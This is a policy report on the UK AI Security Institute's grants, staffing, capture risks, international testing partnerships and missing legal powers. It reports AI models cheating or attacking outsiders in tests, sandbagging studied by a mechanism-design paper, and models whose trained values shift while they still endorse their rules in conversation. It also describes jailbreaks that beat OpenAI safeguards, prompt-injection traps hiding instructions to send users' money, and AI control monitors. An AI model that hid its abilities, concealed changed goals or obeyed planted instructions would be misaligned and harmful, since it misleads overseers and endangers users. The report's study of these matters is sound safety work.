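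Even less is known about the Challenge Fund, which was worth £5 million according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It was for universities and nonprofits studying topics such as AI misuse and attacks on AI systems. AISI's *Grants* sensibly asked for research that would not happen without the money. The fund could pay for at least 25 projects, but AISI has not announced any winners, so outsiders cannot tell whether the money was spent or whether it was spent well.

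The Alignment Project pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. It started with just over £15 million, according to AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025), and new backers raised that to £27 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the 60 were chosen from more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. If all £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

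AISI and ministers both promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* called a similar programme that year "unlikely", though AISI still expected to offer other academic grants. AISI did not explain the change, but one reason may be that several of the people who ran the fund left in 2026 to start a nonprofit called Resolution.

### How could a grant affect a frontier developer?

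A grant can draw researchers to problems that companies neglect. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist and one of those who left for Resolution, had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that safety work inside companies tends to cover a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink and partly because staff concentrate on what only a company can do. OpenAI broadly agrees. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the company is well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but that outsiders should explore ideas that would still matter if today's methods stopped working.

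The Alignment Project has funded some unusual research. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Today's optimisers settle on solutions that are hard to predict, but theirs follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from badly behaved models. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read.

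The number of applications shows that many researchers wanted the money. It doesn't show how many of them would have worked on alignment anyway.

Grants can also train people whom companies later hire. The Alignment Project pays for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, although it does not fund training as such and expects teams to have the skills they need. No developer is publicly known to have hired someone who learned the field on an AISI grant, but few people could have taken that route yet because AISI announced the awards only in February 2026.

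Research grants can influence developers most directly when a company adopts a method that a grant paid for, or drops one that a grant-funded study showed to be inadequate. Two papers from September 2026 show what the Alignment Project has produced so far.

### An economic theory of dishonest AI

AISI funded two specialists in mechanism design, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, and their colleagues to apply the field's tools to AI. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules, such as those of an auction, so that people with private information have a reason to be honest.

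The first paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), considers how to design rules for an AI agent without knowing what it wants or what it can do. It assumes that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one, since a model that can't solve a hard problem has no way to produce the solution. The rules therefore have to discourage strong agents from posing as weak ones, but not the reverse.

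The economists use this to derive a revelation principle, which lets a designer consider only rules under which the agent reports honestly and follows instructions. They also work out which policies such rules can achieve, and when a designer can keep several agents in check by asking each what it believes about the others. One application is to sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

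The paper is preliminary and uses stylised examples, so a developer could not immediately apply it to a real model. One of its three authors, Andrew Koh, lists both Google DeepMind and Columbia University as employers, which should at least help the ideas reach a developer. Nothing suggests that the grant led to his job at Google DeepMind.

### A popular training method under test

The other paper tests a method that companies already take seriously. The text that a model first learns from includes many stories about AI turning on people. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Geodesic Research, a nonprofit in Cambridge, reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI at this early stage made the finished model behave better. It also reports that most of the benefit came from the last 10% of this early training. Developers can therefore add the documents to a partly trained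 model, a step known as alignment midtraining, instead of starting again.

OpenAI ran a follow-up, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. Geodesic says that frontier developers now use such techniques "in production", citing Anthropic as its example. If so, this is the best case of a developer adopting a method from a group that AISI supports. But the claim is Geodesic's own, and it is uncertain how much AISI contributed. Geodesic thanks AISI for computing power and for a research sponsor (an AISI scientist who advises an outside team). It says philanthropists funded it and does not mention an AISI grant.

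The Alignment Project then helped pay for a study of whether the method is reliable. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model chooses ships for trading voyages. They gave one model early training on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then learned the job from the same 8,192 examples, in which the fair choice was always the profitable one too. Because the examples fit both motives, any difference between the models had to come from the earlier documents.

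When the researchers made the two motives conflict, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed so that profit took priority over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as the first model had, so a company that only interviewed its model would have missed the change.

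Another experiment used a charter of seven rules. The documents used in early training covered all seven, but the later examples demonstrated only five. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version never trained on documents about the charter. The early training helped, but few companies would accept a safety rule that a model follows about half the time.

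Baines and colleagues conclude that public evidence is not enough to say that midtraining solves the core difficulties of alignment. They used a made-up task and open models, and frontier developers may have better methods that they keep private. Even so, they publicly tested an assumption that matters to at least two large companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have had about three months to respond, and it is too soon to tell whether either will train its models differently.

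Most of the other Alignment Project grants are also too recent to judge. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended that projects last six to 24 months, so some may run into 2028.

### Should AI companies pay for this research?

Four large technology companies back the Alignment Project. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total, and Microsoft gave an undisclosed amount. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic promised computing power, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Google DeepMind is not listed as a backer. The other supporters include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities and investment funds.

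At the average award, OpenAI's money pays for about 12 projects that might otherwise have gone unfunded. University researchers can rarely afford the computing power that large experiments need. A company may also be more likely to read research it helped pay for.

The objection is that these companies could shape research meant to reveal problems with their own products. How much influence they could have depends on how the fund chooses its projects. Applicants first submitted a short outline, which AISI's research sponsors judged for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. The 101 shortlisted teams then spent a few weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor. A separate panel assessed the full applications and excluded the sponsors so that nobody judged a proposal they had helped to write. A selection board made the final decisions.

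Those safeguards are good against favouritism by AISI staff but weaker against influence from funders. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to score applications "according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest, but it has not published which funders scored applications or whether their scores changed any result.

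OpenAI says its money did not influence the process and only increased the number of vetted projects the fund could support. This is believable because OpenAI was not among the backers when applications closed in September 2025, and AISI announced its contribution the following February. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had backed the fund since its launch, so they had more opportunity to affect the choice of projects, but there is no evidence that they did.

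The fund's expert advisers, who guide its research focus, also have links to companies and grantees. The advisers AISI lists include Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine, a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Another adviser is Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero won a grant. Experts without such ties would be hard to find in a small field, which makes it more important to know who took part in which decisions.

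Researchers may also face pressure after they win a grant. AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the funder and the project, and that they should check the requirements before releasing results. Such limits could benefit a company even if it never suppressed a paper, because a researcher who hopes for another grant may avoid subjects the company might object to.

The midtraining study is some evidence against the worst version of this worry, because it found serious weaknesses in a method on which two of the fund's backers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have both published work. But one critical paper cannot rule out bias in how proposals were selected, and AISI does not publish the ones it rejects. The fund's purpose may matter more than any interference. It pays for research on how to make powerful AI safe to build, which companies also want, and is less likely to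 attract proposals on whether they should build it.

Company money is therefore probably worth taking for this kind of technical research, as long as the companies do not score grant applications. Taking it to test the companies' own models would be harder to defend, and AISI funds that testing itself.

### Is AISI the right body to give out grants?

There is no reliable public figure for what frontier developers spend on their own alignment research, so nobody can compare AISI's contribution with theirs. Tom Quinn, a technology journalist, questioned whether the fund could keep up with the industry's growth.

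AISI was an important outside funder at first, but less so a year later. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about three times as much. But the British research agency ARIA had already committed £59 million to a single AI safety programme, and Resolution has since received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, which is more than four times the Alignment Project's total (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

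In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued that AISI should not become a research funder. They consider its technical staff its most critical asset and want it to focus on work where it adds something unique. They still want AISI to help decide, with ARIA, which research matters most, and to lend its experts to the work.

AISI was already funding research by then, but the concern about staff time is reasonable. Sponsors worked with 101 shortlisted teams for several weeks each, and AISI told applicants to expect monthly calls with their sponsor. Sixty projects would mean about 60 calls a month, leaving sponsors less time to test models.

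Expert advice may also be the most valuable thing AISI gives a grantee, because many funders can provide money but few have staff who test unreleased models. The Systemic Safety Grants offer a compromise, in which the national research councils ran most of the selection and AISI made the final choice. AISI has lost much of its alignment team and private money is now plentiful, so it has a stronger case for advising other funders than for running another large fund of its own.

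## Does hiring from AI companies help or weaken it?

AISI hired some of its most senior researchers from the companies whose models it tests. They brought skills the civil service lacked and probably made it easier for AISI to work with developers. But they have former colleagues at those companies, may own shares in them, and might want to go back. AISI's published work gives little sign that these ties have softened its findings, but AISI discloses too little about its staff's interests for outsiders to rule that out.

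### Who came from where

| Person | Before AISI | At AISI | Later or other roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investor | Chair since June 2023, when it was still the Taskforce | Partner at the investment firm Plural |
| Geoffrey Irving | Led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind | Research director from April 2024, then chief scientist | Left in 2026 to start the nonprofit Resolution; planned to keep advising AISI |
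| Jade Leung | Led OpenAI's governance team | Chief technology officer by May 2024, vice-chair from September 2026 | Became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025 |
| Tomek Korbak | Researcher at Anthropic | Worked on AI control and safety cases | Went to OpenAI |
| Adam Beaumont | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Interim director from 2025 | Returned to GCHQ in August 2026 |
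| Henry de Zoete | Prime Minister's AI adviser until July 2024 | Director since August 2026 | |

People from companies have mostly run AISI's research, and people from government have run the organisation. Beaumont took over from the founding director, Oliver Ilott, who had moved to a more senior AI post in DSIT, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. De Zoete has worked in both government and business. He helped set up AISI, and UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) notes that he also founded a startup. Leung's background is in policy more than engineering. Before OpenAI, she spent three years at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation she co-founded, according to BusinessCloud.

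AISI's *About* page describes the technical staff as coming from industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories but gives no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell what share of them once worked for a frontier developer.

### Where people go afterwards

Tomek Korbak moved from AISI to OpenAI, a frontier developer. The profile *Tomek Korbak*, from the research training programme MATS, describes his work at both organisations but gives no dates. At AISI he studied AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. At OpenAI he worked on monitoring AI agents for misalignment.

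A move like this can spread AISI's ideas. Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that no developer had control measures in place when AISI began studying them, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both since deployed such monitors. It isn't known how much Korbak or AISI contributed to that change.

The government does not publish where junior staff go next, so there may be other such moves. Irving and several members of the alignment team went to a nonprofit instead. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create AISI, left in August 2024 without naming a new employer, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

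Anthropic has also hired people who worked near AISI:

- Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy at DSIT, joined in March 2025.
- James Lowe, DSIT's head of AI engineering, joined in December 2025.
- Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs found no suggestion that he had acted in office in the hope of this one (ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*).
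- Matt Clifford, the architect of the government's AI strategy, resigned as chair of the research agency ARIA on 7 September 2026 after an MP objected to his new job at Anthropic (Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026)).

Clifford's case shows that controls on conflicts of interest can fail. ARIA was a customer of Anthropic, and The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that a government department had examined the conflict and approved safeguards, which collapsed within five days of coming before Parliament. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 that same month without giving it to AISI, so none of these connections protected AISI's access.

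Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, became a senior adviser at CAISI, the UK institute's American counterpart, and then joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

### Pay and hiring rules

AISI pays technical staff far more than their civil service grade would normally allow. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 job advert. At the top level, £74,605 is base salary and £70,395 is a "technical allowance". Across the scale, the allowance adds about 60% to 100% to the base salary.

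AI companies still pay much more than AISI. The Star reports that many of AISI's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, so some of them may earn a tenth of what they could elsewhere. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

AISI also had to hire faster than the civil service usually does. Officials normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition, but the Civil Service Commission, which regulates their recruitment, can allow exceptions. The Commission explained in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that it did so for AISI because the institute needed skills it could not find elsewhere in government, and because its candidates were used to employers who took about a week from application to first day.

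The Commission tried out "class approvals", which let AISI appoint a small number of people without seeking approval for each one. AISI had to keep to agreed types of role, hold technical and behavioural interviews, and report whom it hired. The Commission later allowed more appointments and extended the method to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission also publishes the names of the most highly paid or senior recruits. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people at AISI, including research engineers, the head of alignment and the chief information security officer. All 15 were appointed for 24 months. The list omits their previous employers, so readers can't tell from it how many came from AI companies.

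Two-year contracts suit people who want a spell in public service before returning to industry. But a tester on such a contract may start looking for the next job while still testing a likely employer's models.

### Does company experience make AISI more credible?

The argument for hiring from AI companies is that testing unreleased models takes rare skills found mostly at a few companies, and that developers share more with testers they respect.

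AISI's record supports the view that hiring from AI companies helps. Its staff have built a convincing copy of Anthropic's internal coding set-up from the outside and found universal jailbreaks that beat defences OpenAI had already strengthened. In the spring of 2026, Davies's team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. But the July 2026 incident showed that research skill isn't enough to keep a test under control.

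The second premise is only partly true. Experience inside a company is most useful for judging how it trains and protects its models. It matters less for hacking and biology, where AISI can hire from universities, security firms and the intelligence services. Yarin Gal, a former AISI research director, is a professor, and Davies learned how to defeat a developer's safeguards without a career at one.

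When Irving left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a developer. He later called this "a bad take" and blamed his "AI lab blinders". His experience is a reason not to hire too many people from the same few companies, because they may bring those companies' assumptions with them.

The timing fits the third premise. Irving started in April 2024 and Leung was chief technology officer by May, shortly before Anthropic is first known to have given AISI an unreleased model. According to The Star, by April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. But the agreement with the American institute and the bad press over missing access also came in spring 2024, so it is impossible to say how much the new recruits mattered.

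The respect AISI earns by hiring from AI companies has limits. AISI had a former DeepMind team leader among its senior scientists when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without showing it to AISI first. In September 2026, neither Leung's years at OpenAI nor AISI's long collaboration with Anthropic counted for much against a request from the White House.

AISI seems to see both the value and the danger of close ties with AI companies. In June 2026, it advertised for a *Chief Research Officer* to lead the institute alongside its director, asking for credibility with "frontier laboratories" and for "the intellectual rigour and independence required of a public institution".

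### How could close ties weaken AISI?

Regulators and inspectors sometimes come to serve the industry they are meant to check, a problem political scientists call capture. It rarely requires bribery. A tester may trust a former colleague's explanation too readily, own shares that would lose value after a bad result, or hope for a job at the company. Testers may also fear that AISI will lose its access if they report a harsh finding.

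Staff hired from AI companies can also affect policy. Within days of starting, Irving advised on the wording of the Seoul commitments, which OpenAI and Google later signed. His role was to get the technical details right, which few civil servants could have done. But a critic could fairly ask whether someone without his background would have pressed for tighter wording.

However, people who leave a developer for a government salary are not a random sample of its staff. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that market forces constantly push companies to put speed before caution. He had also felt uneasy that safety research inside companies speeds up AI progress. Someone who gave up company pay for those reasons may be harder on a former employer than an outsider.

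The pay gap and short contracts make it harder to dismiss the concern that testers will go easy on companies they hope to join. But leniency doesn't necessarily help an ambitious tester, because developers want people who can find flaws in their models, and exposing a serious flaw in public demonstrates that skill. The incentive to hold back is probably stronger for managers, who have to maintain the relationship with the company.

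OpenAI gave AISI pre-release access to GPT-6.2 Astra only six weeks after AISI published critical findings on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. This offers some reassurance that AISI can criticise a developer without losing access.

### What the rules cover

The government dealt with Hogarth's conflicts of interest in detail. He had invested in several AI companies. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he sold his holdings in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from his holding in Stability AI. The sale prices were based on the shares' value when he became chair in June 2023, so he could not profit from later events. Selling cost him a great deal, since Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and The Star reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion.

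Hogarth also agreed not to share confidential information with outside interests and to stay out of Plural's decisions on companies within AISI's scope. DSIT has not updated the published record since February 2025, and it lists his term as ending in December 2025, although he is still chair.

Much less is public about everyone else. AISI does not seem to have published a policy on whether its researchers may keep shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It may well have an internal one, and the Civil Service Code forbids officials from misusing their position for private gain. But companies often pay researchers partly in shares, and a few years' worth could easily be worth more than an AISI salary. Apollo Research, a much smaller private tester, described its approach in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

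The rules on later jobs are clearer. The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* require most civil servants to ask permission for a new job in their first year out of government if they have dealt with the employer or seen its competitors' commercial secrets. The period is two years for senior staff. Almost any tester who moved to a frontier developer within that time would have to apply. The department can impose a waiting period or restrict what the person does in the new job.

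In practice, the conditions on departing staff vary. According to DSIT, McGregor had to avoid contact with the government for three months and could not lobby for Anthropic's particular benefit for a year, but she could work on the company's existing agreement with the government. Lowe had no waiting period and started at Anthropic the day after he left, though his conditions included a ban on using privileged information.

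These rules limit what people do after they leave, so they do little to stop a tester from going easy on a company before applying to work there. The public also learns little about how the rules are applied, because departments publish decisions only about senior officials. DSIT's lists for January 2025 to March 2026 identify nobody as a member of AISI, but they don't cover its junior researchers. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) presented AISI as a place to study AI away from the industry's conflicts of interest. Its staff's salaries are free of those conflicts, but their savings and career plans may not be.

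### What would show capture?

The clearest evidence that hiring from AI companies weakens AISI would be a draft it softened after a company complained, a result it withheld to protect a developer, or a pattern of treating one company more leniently than its rivals.

AISI did not publish its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. This does not by itself show that companies have captured AISI, since a government has good reasons to keep quiet about how well a model can help with biological weapons. There is no evidence that Anthropic asked AISI to withhold the findings. Softened results would be harder to detect than withheld ones, because drafts and companies' comments on them are normally private.

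AISI's *Blog* lists evaluations of named models from Anthropic, OpenAI and several Chinese developers, but none of a named Google model. Irving came from Google DeepMind, so a reader might suspect that his past job explains the gap. But he had also worked at OpenAI, as had Leung, and AISI has criticised OpenAI's models in detail. Another possible explanation is that Google agreed to less publication or gave AISI fewer models.

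AISI's published criticism is good evidence against capture. In 2026 it named the OpenAI and Anthropic models that had cheated or attacked outsiders in its tests. It was especially critical of Anthropic's Mythos 5, although AISI's chair had been an early investor in Anthropic. An institute anxious to please either company would have left the names out, as AISI had done in its Trends Report.

But those findings concern how models behave, and companies can present them as shared research problems. Saying publicly that a company was wrong to release a model, or had refused to provide one, would take more independence. AISI's staff have not had to make either statement, because AISI leaves release decisions to developers and ministers have declined to say which companies refuse access.

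AISI could answer many of the remaining doubts by publishing its rules on shareholdings and a yearly count of the technical staff who joined from each developer or left for one. Publishing these would not reveal anything about a company's models.

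## What has it gained from working with other governments' institutes?

AISI has improved its testing methods by working with other governments' institutes, many of which now use its tools. Its closest partner, the American institute, has tested unreleased models with it. But there is no public evidence that any of these partnerships has led a reluctant developer to hand over a model.

### The partnership with the United States

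The UK and US governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, five months after announcing their institutes. According to *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the UK government's summary, the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do research together and look into exchanging staff. They also planned to share information, subject to national laws and to contracts.

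Official accounts differ on whether the deal covered access to models. AISI's notice, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, says the institutes agreed to "share model access", but the government's summary does not. The summary covers only "key elements", so the full memorandum may go further. The condition about contracts could still be a serious limit, because a developer's agreement with one institute might forbid that institute from sharing a model or its results with the other.

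The institutes soon did more than the summary required. In autumn 2024 they jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI is not known to have tested unreleased models with any other foreign partner.

### A network of ten

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched a wider group of institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, Germany and Italy had signed the founding document and were potential members, but Kenya took the last place.

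The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, with the US as chair. The Network's mission statement, quoted in NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), calls it "a forum" for technical expertise. Members agreed to work on safety research, good testing practice, common ways of interpreting results, and sharing information with countries at all stages of development. In practice, they hold meetings, run joint tests and write guidance.

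In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025) noted in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* that other bodies had already dropped "safety" from their names. AISI had done so in February and the American institute in June. The new name suits the Network's testing work but doesn't cover some of its broader plans from 2024, such as research on fake images and other AI-generated content.

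The UK also became the Network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The role lets AISI organise the members' work and draft documents with them, but gives it no authority over them.

### How a joint test works

The Network has published three joint tests. The first, in November 2024, used Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The second tested whether safeguards work in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, were usually slightly less safe in other languages than in English.

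The Network's third and largest test, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. Nine members took part: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Staff collected 156 tasks in English, mostly from public tests, and reworded questions as instructions, so "how can I do this" became "do this for me". Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not do real damage.

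The institutes translated the tasks into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore then ran them on two unnamed models, one large and closed, the other smaller and open-weight. Two more models judged the results, and staff at the institutes judged them separately.

An agent passed if it refused a harmful task or completed an innocent one safely. The larger model passed about 46% of the time and the smaller one about 23%. These figures reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it could not complete an innocent task. In the English tests, this happened in about 30% of the innocent tasks.

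Poor skills could also make a model look safer. Canada's institute found that hidden malicious instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, probably because the models were worse at following Farsi. It expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language. AISI would have struggled to find this without Farsi speakers.

The AI judges disagreed with human judges in about 23% and 28% of cases and were usually more lenient. They classed one request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. The institutes concluded that AI judges could not yet replace people for this work.

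AISI led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 public challenges. They began with identical settings, allowing ten attempts per challenge and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They then changed one setting at a time, such as the token limit, the agent's tools or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

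The choice of challenges affected the results most. Removing one tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. AISI later found that newer models benefit from much larger limits, a possibility Seah and colleagues had allowed for.

A higher temperature made one of the two models less successful, but the report contradicts itself about which one. Its analysis names Model E, while its conclusions and AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary published at the time, name Model F. Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, turned up in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, so the test may have underestimated both models.

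The exercise gave AISI language skills and extra staff time, and gave other institutes experience with AISI's statistical software, HiBayES. It also led the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) to run a joint study, without relying on the UK, of how agents leak data during ordinary use.

### Agreeing on good practice

In February 2026, shortly before the India AI Impact Summit, AISI published what members had agreed in San Diego. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points, including that testers should say what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are.

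Most of this is ordinary good science, and the open questions show more clearly how far the members still had to go. People at the meeting could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, and had not settled how much testers should disclose when their methods could help someone misuse a model.

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, when the Network completed its first guidance document. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance advises outside testers on choosing tests, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best and keeping proper records. Canada's institute also published a paper arguing that testers should disclose as much as possible, except details that could help people build weapons or defeat safeguards.

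The guidance could make it harder for a developer to dismiss a bad result as the product of one institute's unusual method. But it covers what testers should do once they have a model, and includes no request for developers to provide one.

### Australia, Germany and the "middle powers"

AISI's access to unreleased models has made other governments want to work with it. In April 2026, weeks after AISI published its results on Claude Mythos Preview, then technology secretary Liz Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from the institute. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners in a field that the US and China dominate.

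The UK signed a memorandum with Australia on 25 May. The two countries' institutes agreed to share information about what frontier models can do and to research new risks together, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The agreement also allows staff exchanges. The Australian Government (2026) said its institute was still being set up.

A joint statement with Germany followed on 30 June. In the text published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, the countries promise to share testing practice, align research priorities and exchange expertise. Germany's digital minister said the arrangement respected the powers of the EU's AI Office. The published accounts of the two agreements do not mention sharing unreleased models.

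For now, AISI probably has more to offer these partners than they have to offer it. Germany decided to create its institute only three weeks before the joint statement. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) write in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the country will depend heavily on what foreign institutes choose to share until its own is fully built.

Developers may object to some of that sharing. The German institute began inside two agencies that also enforce regulations, and Pralle and colleagues warn that companies may fear their confidential information will be used against them. If AISI shared such information with the German institute, the companies it came from might trust AISI less too.

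Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that, in the longer term, AISI could act as an honest broker on technical questions because Britain is not an AI superpower. AISI is well placed to do this among the Network's members, but they do not include China.

### The International AI Safety Report

AISI has also helped governments work from the same evidence. It coordinated the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in May 2024 as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. AISI says the report reviews the evidence on AI progress and risks and explains where experts disagree.

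Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, so AISI did more to organise the work than to decide its conclusions. The report didn't require any developer to grant AISI access. But any effect on companies would come through the decisions of governments that read it, so AISI's share of the influence is almost impossible to measure.

### Does the Network give its members leverage?

The Network has made progress on testing methods but has shown no sign of bargaining with developers. Institutes that agree on how to test a model can compare results and avoid one another's mistakes. To gain bargaining power, they would need to have something developers want, such as market access or relief from repeated tests, and be willing to withhold it.

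Members could gain some power by pooling their access, so that a developer that gave a model to one institute would in effect give it to several. There is no public case of this, and every model the Network has named in its joint tests was already public. Pooling would also be hard without the developer's consent, since a company that runs a model on its own computers decides who gets a login. The company would probably object, because each extra tester increases the risk of a leak.

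A simpler option would be a joint request from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK for access to every frontier model two weeks before release. A company might find that harder to refuse than a request from the UK alone, because those members include several of its largest foreign markets. But the Network has not published any such request.

Governments could also agree to accept one another's tests. A developer might gladly give one institute three weeks with a model if this spared it nine other tests. The Network's guidance is a step towards this, but no member has announced that it will accept another's result in place of its own. Mutual acceptance would also give developers little incentive where testing is voluntary, because a company that does not want to be tested ten times can already refuse.

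### Losing the Americans

The Network would find it hard to bargain over American models without American support, and the US government's priorities have changed. In June 2025 the government turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the U.S. Department of Commerce told the new body to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure that the US dominates international AI standards.

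Even so, AISI and the US institute continued to test developers' safeguards together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The US also remained a member of the Network.

The US has been less active in the joint tests, though. It helped lead the first, but the reports on the second and third do not list it as a participant. The second took place in February 2025, four months before CAISI was created, so that change cannot explain the US's absence. The third test still used American work, a version of the Cybench hacking test written by CAISI.

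The partnership with CAISI did not stop the White House from asking Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 to hold models back from British testers. CAISI, a separate part of the US government, may have had no say in the request.

There is no public evidence that other members of the Network helped Britain regain access. They may have raised the matter privately, but they had little to offer in place of that access because the withheld models were American.

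The account of the reversal that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times covered only British access to American models. Nothing suggests that Britain obtained the same terms for the other members of the Network it coordinates.

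## Would legal powers have secured more?

A legal duty to submit models would probably have given AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before Google released it in 2025. The duty would have helped much less in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to hold models back. In 2024 Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but its government has not introduced a bill, and by December 2026 a senior minister was arguing against one.

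### The bill that did not come

In May 2024, before Labour took office, the Commons science committee wanted the next government to "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators lacked the powers they needed, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. Labour went further in its manifesto that summer, promising binding regulation of the few companies developing frontier AI.

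In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), a technology minister, replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, at the point where people use them. That policy is reasonable for a bank's chatbot, but no existing regulator is responsible for checking a frontier model before its release. The science minister has also said that the voluntary arrangement could stay (MLex, *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*). Heaton (2026) noted in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* that there was still no bill in September 2026.

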